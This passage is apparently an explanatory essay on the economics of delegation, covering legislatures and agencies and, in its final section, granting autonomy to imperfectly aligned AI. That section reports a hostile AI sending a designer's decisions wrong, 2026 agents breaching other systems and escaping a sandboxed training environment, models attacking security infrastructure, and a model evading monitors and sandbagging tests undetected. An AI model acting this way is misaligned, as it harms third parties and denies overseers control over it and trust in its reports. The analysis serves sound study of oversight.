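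All of this assumes that the principal knows the direction of the agent's bias. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026), a companion paper, covers agents that want less than the principal and some agents that want less in low states and more in high ones, but it still assumes that the principal knows the agent's preferences.

### An AI that may be aligned or hostile

A principal can also keep the decision and limit the information its adviser receives. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study a designer who decides which patients should receive a risky treatment, such as cardiac ablation for an irregular heartbeat. An AI system may be able to identify the patients who would benefit, but the designer does not know whether the AI is aligned (it reports the truth) or hostile (it tries to make the designer's decisions as bad as possible).

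The designer gains 1 for treating a patient who needs it, loses 1 for treating one who does not, and gets 0 for leaving a patient untreated. Existing data show the share of patients who need treatment. The designer picks another patient attribute without knowing how it relates to needing treatment, and asks the AI to report the relationship. The designer then treats every group in which at least half of the patients need treatment, according to the report. Even a hostile AI has to keep its report consistent with the existing data, or the designer would detect the lie.

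Suppose 40 percent of patients need treatment. Without the AI, the designer treats nobody and gets 0, since treating everyone would give 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. Now suppose the AI may use an attribute that 40 percent of patients have. In the best case, these are exactly the patients who need treatment and the AI reports this, so the designer gets 0.4.

In the worst case, the same 40 percent of patients need treatment, but a hostile AI reports that none of them do and that two-thirds of the other 60 percent do. Two-thirds of 60 percent is also 40 percent, so the report is consistent with the data. The designer treats the 60 percent who don't need it and gets −0.6.

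Fudenberg and Liang plot each choice of attribute by its worst and best outcomes. At the distrust point, the designer gives the AI no information, and both outcomes equal what the designer could get alone. At the trust point, the designer gives the AI an attribute that could identify every patient who needs treatment. When fewer than a third or more than two-thirds of patients need treatment, the best available choices form a straight line between these points. Moving along this line toward the trust point improves the best outcome and worsens the worst outcome by the same amount.

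Attributes that isolate a rare group lie partway along the line. Suppose 25 percent of patients need treatment and the AI may use an attribute that 1 percent of patients have. It can report that all of these patients need treatment, and the designer will treat them. It cannot get the other 99 percent treated, because it would have to report that at least half of them need treatment, and the designer knows that only a quarter of all patients do. A hostile AI can therefore cause at most 1 percent of patients to be treated unnecessarily, and an aligned AI can do only an equal amount of good. Several rare attributes have the same effect as one if the groups they isolate add up to the same share of patients.

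A designer who weighs the aligned and hostile cases by their probabilities should give the AI full information if it is more likely to be aligned, and none if it is more likely to be hostile. Partial information is strictly better only for a designer who sets a limit on acceptable harm, such as wrongly treating at most 10 percent of patients.

When 40 percent of patients need treatment, partial information has a further advantage. If the attribute marks 20 percent of patients or more, a hostile AI can also direct treatment to everyone without the attribute, by reporting that at least half of them need treatment. If the attribute marks just under 20 percent, that report would contradict the data. The worst and best outcomes are then close to −0.2 and 0.2. Fudenberg and Liang call this the hedge point. By their formulas, the designer should trust the AI fully if the chance that it is hostile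 is below one-third, hedge if the chance is between one-third and one-half, and give the AI no information if the chance is above one-half.

Among groups where between one-third and two-thirds of patients need treatment, the designer should hedge first in the group where that share is furthest from half. If the share is 65 percent in one group and 52 percent in another, hedging in the first group should start when the chance that the AI is hostile reaches 12.5 percent, and hedging in the second when it reaches about 48 percent. Hedging in the second group gives up much of the AI's usefulness because it lets the AI influence the treatment of only 4 percent of the patients.

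These thresholds assume that a hostile AI would produce the worst case and an aligned AI the best case. Both cases also assume that the attribute perfectly predicts who needs treatment. If the attribute were unrelated to need in the 40 percent example, an aligned AI would add nothing, but a hostile one could still get 60 percent of patients treated and leave the designer 0.12 worse off. A designer who doubts that an attribute is informative therefore has less reason to give it to the AI than the thresholds suggest.

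The designer may know something about how informative an attribute could be. Fudenberg and Liang also let the designer choose how informative it can be, for populations in which at most a third of patients need treatment. When the designer is moderately suspicious of the AI, the best attributes can prove that a patient needs treatment but not that a patient doesn't. Suppose that 25 percent of patients need treatment and the AI is as likely to be hostile as aligned. The best attribute marks 13 percent of patients, who may all need treatment, and guarantees that at least 13 percent of any group need it. A hostile AI then cannot find a group in which treatment is always wrong. The designer's expected gain is only 0.018, but it would be zero with unrestricted attributes.

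Fudenberg and Liang consider only a single round of decisions and an AI that is either completely aligned or completely hostile. They leave partial alignment to future work, though most agents in delegation models are partially aligned.

### Greedy agents and hostile ones

A biased agent in the running example always wants a higher policy than the legislature does, but its preferred policy still rises when the legislature's does. A hostile agent wants the policy to be as far as possible from the legislature's preferred one, and a cap does little to prevent this. If the legislature permits everything from −10 to 1.7, a hostile agent chooses −10 in most states and the legislature loses 153 on average, compared with 36.3 when the agent has a bias of 20. Limits of −2.7 and 2.7 reduce the loss from a hostile agent to 67, still twice what the legislature would lose by deciding alone.

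If the agent is equally likely to be an ally or hostile, the best permitted range in the running example shrinks to the single policy 0. Given a little freedom, an ally would move the policy slightly in the right direction and a hostile agent would move it equally far in the wrong direction, so the expected gains and losses cancel. In Fudenberg and Liang's model, the designer stops sharing information at the same odds for the same reason. When the alternative to an ally was an agent that wanted too much, rather than a hostile one, the legislature could still gain from delegating with only a 10 percent chance of an ally.

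A legislature that sets fixed limits therefore has to decide whether it fears greed or sabotage, and it also needs rough odds. He and colleagues' lottery does not require these odds, but it guards only against greedy agents, whose bias has a known direction and is below a known maximum. Of these methods, only restricting information was designed for an agent that would deliberately choose the worst policy.

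That protection works only if the designer keeps the power to decide and has data to check reports against. An agency that rules on thousands of similar permit applications could use it, because past cases show roughly what share deserve approval. A national soot limit is a single decision with no such record, so Congress would have to limit which policies the Administrator may choose. A hostile Administrator could do more damage within those limits than one who was merely too strict.

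## What statutes, surveys and experiments show

To test the ally principle on a real legislature, a researcher has to measure how much discretion a law gives an agency and how far the agency's preferences are from the legislature's. Bolton and Thrower (2015) attribute the slow progress of testing largely to the difficulty of measuring discretion, and Jo wrote in 2010 that researchers had no proper measure of agency preferences. Most studies therefore compare unified government, in which one party holds both the executive and the legislature, with divided government. They assume that agencies mostly follow the president or governor, so agencies' preferences are further from the legislature's under divided government.

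### Major American laws

The best-known test covers 257 important federal laws from 1947 to 1992. Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, took the summary of each law in the *Congressional Quarterly* and worked out what share of its major provisions gave the executive branch discretion. They then checked which of fourteen kinds of constraint the law contained, such as spending limits, expiry dates and required public hearings, and reduced the share accordingly:

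discretion = share of provisions that delegate × (1 − kinds of constraint present / 14)

For example, if a law delegates authority in 10 of its 40 provisions, its score starts at 25 percent. If it also contains 7 of the 14 kinds of constraint, the score falls to 12.5 percent.

The average law scored 18 percent. Twenty-five laws gave the executive no discretion at all, and most of these dealt with taxes, Social Security or the minimum wage. Laws on health, defense and the environment scored among the highest, including the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1966, at 57 percent.

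Under divided government, discretion was about 4 percentage points lower, after allowing for differences between committees and policy areas. That is roughly a fifth of the average score and a quarter of its standard deviation. A finer measure, the opposition's share of seats in Congress, gave a similar result. When that share rose from 45 to 55 percent, discretion fell by about 3.5 points.

Epstein and O'Halloran also used members' voting records to measure how far each committee was from the rest of its party. Committees write the details of a law when Congress doesn't leave them to the executive. Congress gave the executive more discretion when the committee was further from its party, by about 2 points for a typical difference between committees. It also gave more discretion, by a similar amount, in complex policy areas, where committees held more hearings. This agrees with the uncertainty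 principle, which holds that a legislature delegates more when it knows less.

The index gives every provision equal weight. A provision that lets an agency set a national soot limit counts the same as one that lets it design an application form. Lavertu (2013), who used the underlying data on delegation, calls the measure imperfect but by far the best for coverage across policy issues.

A bigger concern is that the 4 points may partly reflect the passage of time. Discretion declined over the period because Congress attached more constraints to the powers it delegated. Divided government also became more common, occurring in 20 of the 24 years from 1969 to 1992, compared with 8 of the 22 years before that. The article's regressions do not control for the year. Epstein and O'Halloran single out some Congresses that delegated more or less than the party balance would suggest. Those that delegated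 more all sat before the mid-1970s, and those that delegated less all sat later, including both of Jimmy Carter's, when one party controlled both chambers and the presidency.

Their book *Delegating Powers* also examines the question in several other ways, including by looking at how individual members of Congress voted. According to Jo, members were less likely to vote for delegation when the president came from the other party. A general decline in delegation would not easily explain this pattern, because it would reduce support in both parties, whereas a change in the president's party shifts their support in opposite directions.

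### Counting words in Medicaid laws

Studies of Congress cannot show how a legislature's own institutions affect delegation, because those institutions hardly vary. They vary more across the American states. All the states take part in Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, and rising costs put it on every state's agenda in the mid-1990s. In *Legislatures and Statutory Control of Bureaucracy*, Huber, Shipan and Pfahler (2001) counted the words of new law on Medicaid care that 48 states enacted in 1995 and 1996, taking a higher count to mean that the legislature left agencies less discretion.

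Alaska's managed care law used about 600 words to tell the state health department to design at least two pilot projects, and left most of the details to the department. Massachusetts used more than 3,000 words for a similar program and specified who should enroll, how, and where clinics should be. State totals ranged from 216 words in South Dakota to 277,496 in California, with an average of 24,681.

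Huber and colleagues expected distrust of the executive to produce long laws only when legislators have the time and skill to write details, the two chambers agree with each other, and the legislature lacks an easier way to control the agency. They measured time and skill by legislators' pay. The table uses their estimates for the 38 states outside the South to show how many more words a state enacted under divided government than under unified government if its legislature could not veto agency rules.

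| Legislators' annual pay | Both chambers opposed to the governor | One chamber opposed |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | −13,600 | −17,500 |
| $20,000 | +20,100 | −9,800 |
| $40,000 | +65,100 | +400 |

When both chambers opposed the governor, the estimated effect was positive in states that paid legislators more than $11,046, which 29 of the 48 states did. When only one chamber opposed the governor, the threshold was $39,254, which only six states exceeded. If both chambers opposed the governor, a power to veto agency rules reduced the total by about 25,500 words. Legislatures that could strike down a rule later apparently saw less need to write limits in advance.

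These effects are large compared with the average, but the estimates are fragile. The theory does not predict that badly paid legislators will write shorter laws when they distrust the governor, so the negative numbers in the top row may only mean that a straight line fits poorly at low pay. Jo adds that each number in the table combines two estimates, and that Huber and colleagues did not report how the errors in the two are related, so readers cannot tell which of the combined effects differ reliably from zero. Jo finds the results similarly unclear in Huber and Shipan's 2002 book, which examines the same body of Medicaid law.

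Word counts are also an imperfect measure because a legislature that changes more of its policy will write more words even if it trusts the agency completely. Huber and colleagues controlled for the size of each state's Medicaid program and found that recent changes in party control did not predict longer laws. They also counted only new words because some states reprint a whole act when they amend it. California's total is still inflated because the state often passes laws for particular counties, so they adjusted for this separately.

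The importance of pay suggests that some legislatures delegate because they have little choice. According to Boushey and McGrath (2016), most state governments combine a part-time "citizen legislature" with a fully professional executive, which makes delegation more a matter of necessity. A short statute from such a legislature is weak evidence that it trusts the agency. Comparing states without accounting for legislative professionalism could make the ally principle look weaker than it is, or stronger if the less professional legislatures had friendly governors.

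### No effect in welfare, and less freedom for allies

Aid to Families with Dependent Children was the main American cash program for poor families until 1996, and states decided much of how it worked. In *Delegating Power to Bureaucracies*, Volden (2002) studied when state legislatures gave agencies advisory or policymaking powers over the program between 1935 and 1996. He found no general association between delegation and unified government, but the procedures legislatures imposed and the appointment powers they granted differed under unified and divided government.

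That result counts against the claim that closeness makes delegation more frequent, but not necessarily against the claim that it gives an agency more discretion. A legislature that distrusted the governor could still create an agency with policymaking powers and then restrict who appointed its leaders. Volden also found that legislators relied on agencies to resolve uncertainty, especially when they had little information of their own, which is again consistent with the uncertainty principle.

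In *Partisan Alignment and Delegation to the U.S. Bureaucracy*, Palus and Yackee (2017) measured discretion with surveys rather than statutes. They used responses from 6,000 heads of state agencies, covering all 50 states and four decades, to measure how much discretion the officials thought they had. Officials reported less discretion when they were politically aligned with the elected politicians. Palus and Yackee suggest that officials serving under like-minded politicians feel pressure to advance those politicians' priorities.

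The basic model predicts the opposite, and differences in legal limits would make this result more surprising. In the running example, an agency with a bias of 2 has a higher cap than one with a bias of 4 and reaches it half as often, so the less biased agency should feel freer.

One possible explanation is that a statute is only one source of an agency's freedom. An agency also has freedom when its opponents cannot agree on how to overrule it. Suppose changing a policy requires the consent of a legislature that wants 0 and a governor who wants 4. The agency can choose anything between 0 and 4 without being overruled, since any change would make one of them worse off. If the governor instead wants 1, the agency can safely choose only policies between 0 and 1. Alignment among politicians thus reduces this kind of freedom, even if it also makes them willing to write looser laws. Officials who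 answer a survey probably consider both kinds of freedom, along with informal pressure that appears in no statute.

### Choosing between agents

European Union (EU) laws can leave implementation to national administrations, to the European Commission, which is the EU's executive, or to both, so researchers can study which of the two agents gets power. In *The Powers of the Union*, Franchino used 158 major laws adopted between 1958 and 1997 to test a theory that legislators delegate more when policy is complex and when the agent's preferences are close to theirs. Hage (2008), reviewing the book, reports that the evidence supported most of the theory's predictions, and that national administrations received much more authority than the Commission and faced fewer constraints.

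*Where does implementation lie?* (Migliorati 2020) examined a larger sample of 309 laws, using a measure similar to Epstein and O'Halloran's. On a scale from 0 to 100, discretion averaged 12.8 for national administrations and 4.2 for the Commission. The Commission had no discretion in 107 of the laws, compared with 30 for national administrations.

National governments vote on EU laws in the Council of Ministers. Qualified majority voting lets a large enough majority outvote a skeptical government that could have blocked the law under unanimity. It made a law 20 percentage points less likely to leave all the power to national administrations.

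Migliorati also estimated each government's position on a left–right scale from the parties in it. The Commission had more discretion relative to national administrations when the governments whose votes were decisive were further apart on this scale. Franchino had found the same in his earlier sample. When governments disagree, each may worry that the others will implement a law in their own way, and a common agent can protect all of them against that.

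None of this directly tests the ally principle, because the distance is between members of the principal, not between the principal and its agent. In an earlier sample, from 1987 to 1993, Franchino found that the distribution of preferences explained little of the Commission's discretion. In *Institutionalism and Commissions Executive Discretion* (1998), he thought the likely reason was a lack of reliable data and suitable measures. The reason may also be theoretical, since he showed in *A Formal Model of Delegation in the European Union* (2005) that more conflict need not mean less discretion when there are many administrators and a law needs broad support.

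In EU studies, the effect of expertise on delegation depends on who has the expertise. In *Delegating Powers in the European Community*, Franchino found that the Council gave more authority to national institutions when an issue required specialized technical knowledge, because national administrators were its main source. The Council relied more on the Commission when an issue required general management at the European level. Migliorati found that complex laws were more likely to involve the Commission or an EU agency, usually alongside national administrations. The two results are compatible if complex laws need both technical and managerial knowledge.

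American legislatures also shift power between agents. According to Migliorati's summary of Epstein and O'Halloran's book, Congress under divided government gave more discretion to independent regulatory agencies, which the president controls less, than to ordinary departments. Ash, Morelli and Vannoni (2020) derive a similar pattern from a formal model, in which legislators delegate to a governor only under unified government, and to the bureaucracy only when the politicians are divided and the bureaucracy is independent. They tested the model's main implication using the introduction of independent civil services in American states during the twentieth century.

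Newer methods measure discretion from legal texts. A study of state legislation, summarized by PoliSciData, scores laws separately on how specific their instructions to agencies are and how much they delegate to governors. Delegation to governors rose under unified government, as the ally principle predicts. After reforms that made agencies more independent, laws gave them more specific instructions. If independence lets an agency's aims drift away from the legislature's, that result also supports the claim about discretion. But an independent agency is also harder to correct later, so legislatures would have a reason to write more detailed instructions even if the agency's aims had not changed.

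Farhang (2021) describes a similar development in Congress. As the parties have moved further apart, Congress has enacted more significant regulatory policy in fewer laws, and has increasingly designed those laws to limit the power of agencies and the president. It has also written more detailed laws when it relied on lawsuits and courts to enforce them. This pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that a divided government simply delegates its problems to agencies.

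### Delegation in the laboratory

Experimenters can avoid having to measure preferences by assigning them. Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, had participants play a version of Crawford and Sobel's advice game. As the theory predicts, messages carried less information when the players' interests were further apart. But the informed players were more truthful than predicted, and the uninformed players relied on the messages more than predicted.

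If officials and legislators behave similarly, asking for advice is more useful than the earlier calculations suggest. The agency's bias would still matter, but more truthful advice would leave the legislature with less to gain from full delegation.

*The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) reports another experiment, using a game based on Aghion and Tirole's model, in which delegating the decision gives the subordinate more reason to look for a good project. Participants often kept authority even when they would have earned more by delegating it. Many subordinates without authority also put in less effort than would have earned them the most.

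The standard models leave out any value that people place on control for its own sake. Such a value reduces the benefit of delegating by a fixed amount, which makes delegation rarer, especially to agents whose bias already makes them barely worth using. This is consistent with the claim that principals delegate more often to allies. The value placed on control may not affect legislatures as much, since a legislator can also use delegation to avoid blame.

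### Why the studies disagree

Divided government is a rough measure of distance, and that by itself would make effects look smaller than they are. Suppose that close agencies have a bias of 2 and distant ones a bias of 6, so their permitted ranges in the running example are 16 and 8 wide. If 30 percent of agencies are distant under unified government and 70 percent under divided government, the average ranges are 13.6 and 10.4. Comparing the two forms of government would show a difference of 3.2, although the difference between close and distant agencies is 8.

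The size of this error varies with time and place. Huber and colleagues left the South out of their main analysis because southern Democrats were more conservative than other Democrats, so a Democratic legislature and a Republican governor there might not disagree much. Their separate estimates for southern states did not support their theory. Congress had many southern Democrats for much of the period that Epstein and O'Halloran studied, so party labels may have hidden some of its real disagreements.

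Besides increasing distance, divided government makes limits on an agency harder to enact, because the executive has to sign most laws and a governor or president who expects a friendly agency will resist them. The legislature therefore has most reason to write strict limits when they are hardest to enact. Divided politicians may also want an independent agency to do what they cannot agree to do themselves, as in Callander and Krehbiel's model of gridlock. Both effects increase delegation while distrust reduces it, so Volden's finding of no overall association could reflect effects that offset each other.

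The studies also measure different things and bear on different versions of the principle.

| Study | What stands in for distance | Measure of freedom | Claim it bears on | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and O'Halloran | Divided government, opposition seats | Share of provisions that delegate, less constraints | Discretion, partly occurrence | Less under divided government |
| Huber and colleagues | Divided government | New words in Medicaid laws | Discretion | Less if legislators are well paid and united |
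| Volden | Divided government | Advisory and policymaking powers | Occurrence | No general association |
| Migliorati | Conflict among governments | Commission's discretion relative to national administrations | Choice of agent | More for the Commission when governments disagree |
| Palus and Yackee | Partisan alignment | Discretion that agency heads perceive | Discretion in practice | Less for aligned officials |

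Even if the basic model were exactly right, these measures would give different results. Suppose again that the state can lie anywhere from −R to R and that R varies evenly from 0 to 20 across issues, so that the legislature delegates 90 percent of issues to an agency with a bias of 2 and 70 percent to one with a bias of 6. On delegated issues, the agency may choose from a range 2(R − *b*) wide, which averages 18 for the closer agency and 14 for the other. A researcher who counted delegations, or measured discretion only on delegated issues, would find a drop of 22 percent between the two agencies. An index that averaged discretion over all issues, including those not delegated, as Epstein and O'Halloran's does, would fall by 40 percent.

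In other models, the measures can move in opposite directions. When agencies have to invest in expertise, or when they are bad at carrying out policy, as in Huber and McCarty's model, a legislature may have to give a more distant agency wider limits even though it prefers a closer one. A sample that mixes strong and weak agencies could therefore show more discretion for allies, less discretion, or no difference.

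### What the evidence supports

Statutes provide the most support for the claim that closer agencies get more discretion. The evidence comes from federal laws, state Medicaid laws and newer measures based on legal texts. The effect in Epstein and O'Halloran's data is modest, and it may be overstated because of the trend over time or understated because party control is a poor measure of distance. In the states, the effect seems to depend on whether legislators have the resources to write limits into law. Palus and Yackee's survey is the main evidence against the claim, but it measures how much freedom officials feel they have, which can shrink even when the law grants them more.

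The evidence is divided on whether legislatures delegate more often to allies. Individual members of Congress voted as this claim predicts, but Volden found no general association over six decades of welfare policy. Legislatures that distrust the executive often seem to delegate to someone else, or on different terms, rather than keep the decision themselves. The uncertainty principle has more consistent support, since complexity or a lack of information increased reliance on agencies in both American federal law and state welfare policy.

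The claim that a legislature does best with its closest ally remains largely untested. The studies record which powers legislatures granted, but none compares the resulting policies with what the legislature would have wanted had it known the facts. Legislators' choices of agent provide some indirect evidence, but only if legislators choose well, and they rarely choose between equally expert agencies. A direct test would need to measure each agency's aims as well as its expertise. Surveys of officials and records of their political donations could help measure those aims, but would not show how much better an agency's decisions were than the legislature's own guess.

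## Granting autonomy to capable but imperfectly aligned AI

People who delegate work to an AI system face a choice much like the legislature's, because the system may be better informed than they are but have slightly different aims. AI researchers call a system *aligned* when its aims match those of the people it acts for, so a misaligned system is roughly what delegation models call a biased agent. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask how well aligned a system must be before anyone should delegate to it. They point out that people already delegate to agents with different aims, such as financial advisers who charge fees their clients would rather not pay.

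### A box that may be worth opening

Herrmann and colleagues judge an agent by its accuracy, its alignment and its reach. *Accuracy* is how good the agent's beliefs are, which is close to expertise. *Reach* is the range of problems and options available to the agent. Reach has no counterpart in the basic model, because the legislature and the agency choose from the same line of policies.

In the first example, Alice must decide whether to open a box that is equally likely to hold −5, 3 or 8. If she leaves it shut, she gets 0. Opening it gives her 2 on average, so she always opens it. Bob also knows one value that the box does not hold, and each of the three values is equally likely to be the one he rules out. But his payoff from opening the box is equally likely to be 4 higher or 3 lower than Alice's, and she does not know which.

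| Value Bob rules out | Average of the other two | Aligned Bob | Bob with +4 | Bob with −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.5 | opens | opens | opens |
| 3 | 1.5 | opens | opens | leaves it shut |
| 8 | −1 | leaves it shut | opens | leaves it shut |
| **Alice's average payoff** | | **2.33** | **2** | **1.83** |

An aligned Bob would earn Alice 2.33, so she would gain by delegating to him. The Bob she actually faces earns her 1.92 on average, which is less than she gets by deciding for herself. With a bias of +4 he opens every box regardless of what he knows, and with a bias of −3 he leaves too many boxes shut. Herrmann and colleagues score the choices differently, counting a missed gain as a loss and an avoided loss as a gain, but reach the same conclusion.

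Bob can be useful here without being perfectly aligned. If his payoff differed from Alice's by less than 1 in either direction, he would make the same choices as an aligned Bob and earn her the full 2.33. Alice should also delegate if she is unsure whether Bob is aligned or has the distorted payoffs, as long as the chance that he is aligned exceeds one in five.

### One decision or all of them

Alice might instead have to decide whether to trust Bob with any decision that could come up. Herrmann and colleagues call this *universal delegation*, and it requires that she never expect to do better by choosing for herself. They cite a 2021 result by Kevin Dorst and others, which shows that if Alice and Bob share aims, she must trust his beliefs completely. Whenever she learns that he expects something to be worth at least some amount, she must expect it to be worth at least that much too.

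Herrmann and colleagues prove that when Alice's and Bob's aims may differ, universal delegation requires near-perfect alignment. For Alice to delegate every decision to Bob, she would have to agree with him about which of any two options was better if she learned exactly what he believed and wanted. Suppose instead that in some situation she would prefer one option and he would pick another. One can then construct a decision whose options differ only in that situation. Alice would lose by delegating that decision, so she cannot trust Bob with all of them.

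For example, a Bob whose payoff is 0.5 higher than Alice's serves her as well as an aligned Bob would with the box that holds −5, 3 or 8. But he would open a box sure to hold −0.25, which Alice would leave closed. Any distortion, however small, makes Bob choose differently from Alice for some box.

The theorem does not imply that the loss is large. This Bob opens a box only if he expects it to hold more than −0.5, so he never expects Alice to lose more than 0.5 on any decision. If his knowledge were usually worth more than that, she could still gain by handing over all her decisions as a package. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that their result helps explain why full automation might be unwise even with capable AI. That seems right mainly for systems whose misalignment is less uniform. A system that gave no weight to something Alice cared about deeply could serve her well in almost every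 decision and do great harm in the rest.

Alice can tolerate more disagreement when the range of decisions is narrower. In another of their examples, she thinks that rain is as likely as not and expects to be offered a bet that pays 1 if it rains. The agent shares her aims but is much too cautious. It puts the chance of rain at 60 percent when rain is certain and at 40 percent when rain is impossible. At a price of 0.5, the agent takes the bet exactly when it will win, which earns her 0.25 on average. At a price of 0.9, it refuses, as she would have done without its knowledge. She never loses by delegating bets on rain to this agent. Yet if she knew that it put the chance at 60 percent, she would want to take the bet at 0.9, and the agent would still refuse.

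### When skill brings new options

In the basic model, extra expertise never hurts the legislature if the agency's bias stays the same. An EPA that reads more studies can set a better soot limit, but reading them does not give it the power to set anything else. An AI system's skill, however, can give it new options, including some that nobody meant to delegate.

Herrmann and colleagues illustrate reach with another box example. Alice draws one box at random from three whose contents average 2, 0 and −1.67. She leaves the third shut if she draws it, so she earns 0.67 on average. Bob knows no more than she does about what is in any box, but he draws from five: the same three and two more that average 2.5 and 5. If he is aligned, he earns her 1.9 on average. Even if he values every payoff at 4 more than Alice does, and so opens whichever box he draws, he earns her 1.57.

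Now suppose that the two extra boxes average −3 each. An aligned Bob would leave them shut and earn Alice 0.4. The Bob with +4 would open them, leaving her with −1.13. If he could draw only from Alice's three boxes, his distorted payoffs would reduce her payoff by 0.56 compared with an aligned Bob. With the two bad boxes in reach, they reduce it by 1.53, even though his aims and knowledge are the same. Reach can also make a very bad agent worth delegating to. Herrmann and colleagues note that Alice should delegate even to someone who tries to minimize her payoff if his worst option is better than her best one.

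Computer security is a current example of a skill that expands the actions available to an AI model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as able to find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. That skill helps a defender repair a system, but it also gives the model a way into systems that nobody asked it to enter.

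OpenAI plans for two dangers from this skill: the model might act without authorization, or malicious people might use it for attacks. Delegation models are little help with misuse, because an agency does not lend its expertise to anyone who asks. A developer that restricts a model may be guarding against users' aims as much as the model's.

### Limits that may not hold

The basic model assumes that an agency never exceeds its statute. In 2026, however, several AI agents went beyond what their developers had authorized. OpenAI reported that agents running a security test had compromised another company's systems. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, another agent reached a public chatbot in September from a training environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the training run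 stopped about two and a half hours later. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that, in another case, an OpenAI model accessed a health database in Australia.

The harm from an unreliable limit depends on what the agent would do without it. In the running example with a known bias of 2, the legislature would lose only about half a point if the cap never held. If the agent is instead equally likely to be an ally or to have a bias of 20, the best cap is 1.7. The legislature would then do better to decide alone if the biased agent could exceed that cap in more than about 6 percent of cases.

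Agencies also exceed their limits, but the models of that behavior assume that doing so brings them penalties or takes effort. An AI system does not obviously face either deterrent. Developers rely instead on isolating the system, monitoring it and training it to respect limits. A legislature has no equivalent of training, because it can replace an agency's leaders but cannot change what they want.

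Training appears to help, but test results conflict. OpenAI built simulated tasks in which a model could attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving its assigned problem. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56 percent of tests without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. But Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks in the institute's own simulations. A model may stay within the limits its developer trained and tested it on and still break others.

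### Judging how aligned a system is

Many of the models also assume that the principal knows the agent's bias. Herrmann and colleagues call this unrealistic for AI, and an experiment suggests that ordinary users guess it badly. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026), 300 people in the United States made nine choices about risk, delayed payments, sharing money and games of strategy, then predicted the average choice of an AI chatbot deciding on behalf of a human user. The experimenters showed them the chatbot's instructions and paid them a bonus for each prediction within 10 percent of the right answer. The experiment took place in January 2025 and used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model.

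| Problem | People's own choice | Their prediction for the AI | The AI's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens wagered out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens given to a stranger out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

He, Shorrer and Xia measured accuracy on a scale where 0 means that the average prediction matched people's own average choice and 1 means that it matched the AI's. Scores on the nine problems ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. Even these low scores can overstate accuracy, because the scale does not account for direction. In the gambling problem in the table, participants' prediction was further from the AI's choice than their own choices were, but the score was still 0.15.

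People also expected the AI to share their tastes. Someone who gave away 10 tokens more than average in the sharing problem predicted that the AI would give away about 3.5 more. Across the nine problems, the corresponding figure ranged from 1.5 to 4.9. The pattern also appeared in a sharing problem that participants had not faced themselves, so they were not just repeating their earlier answers. Participants who used AI more often did no better. In a later experiment with 300 new people, participants projected their tastes onto other humans to a similar degree, but their average predictions were much more accurate.

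He, Shorrer and Xia show in a model that people who underestimate an AI's bias delegate too much, and that better alignment can then make them worse off. In the running example, someone who loses 33.3 by guessing should give an AI full control only if its bias is below 5.77. Suppose this person believes the bias is half its actual size. If the bias is 12, they think it is 6 and rightly decide for themselves. If developers reduce it to 8, the person thinks it is 4, delegates, and loses 64. Capping the AI's choices would reduce that loss to 35.2, even though the person would set the cap at 6 when the best cap is 2.

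Mistaking one's tastes for typical ones has a similar effect. Suppose an AI serves the average user perfectly, but a user expects it to lean 40 percent of the way toward their own taste. A user whose taste is 9 away from the average delegates and loses 81, while one whose taste is 10 away expects too large a loss from delegating, decides alone and loses 33.3.

These results concern lay users, an old model and problems with no correct answer. He, Shorrer and Xia accept that newer models may behave more as people expect. They think people's tendency to project their own tastes onto AI will last longer, because people with different tastes make different predictions about the same AI.

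Developers can test a model many times before releasing it, but a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, raised this concern about Astra, which shows unusual awareness of being evaluated. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol but harder to monitor. Developers monitor such models partly by reading the reasoning they write before acting, and Astra has more control over what it writes. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected. OpenAI stresses that it found this mostly by instructing the model to evade monitoring.

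How much discretion an agent should get after passing a test depends on how often biased agents also pass it. Suppose again that an agent is equally likely to be an ally or to have a bias of 20, and that allies always pass. If biased agents pass 20 percent of the time, a pass raises the chance that the agent is an ally to 83 percent and raises the best cap on discretion from 1.7 to 4.2. If biased agents recognize the test and pass it 90 percent of the time, a pass raises that chance only to 53 percent and the cap only to 1.8.

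### Who sets the system's aims

The principal in most delegation models sets the agent's limits and bears the consequences. A business that buys an AI service has less control. It delegates to the system, but the vendor has already shaped what the system will recommend through training. Park (2026) calls this *stacked delegation* in *Behavioural feasible set*. The business can change its instructions and procedures, and its staff can rephrase their questions, but neither can change the vendor's training.

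Park tested how far instructions can shift a system's advice, using 20 scenarios in which it had to recommend one of two actions. He compared the same open model before and after the vendor's alignment training. The trained version was much less able to change its recommendation, even when the context gave it a legitimate reason to do so. Leading commercial models were at least about as rigid. In a separate ranking task, the training changed which groups, such as customers or employees, the system put first.

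A system can thus be aligned with its vendor's aims but biased from the point of view of the business that uses it. This differs less from government than Park suggests, because Congress does not choose the heads of agencies either. It writes statutes for officials whom somebody else picked, much as a business writes instructions for a model that somebody else trained. But Congress can rewrite an agency's mandate, while a dissatisfied business may have no remedy except to switch vendors.

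### Two decisions in September 2026

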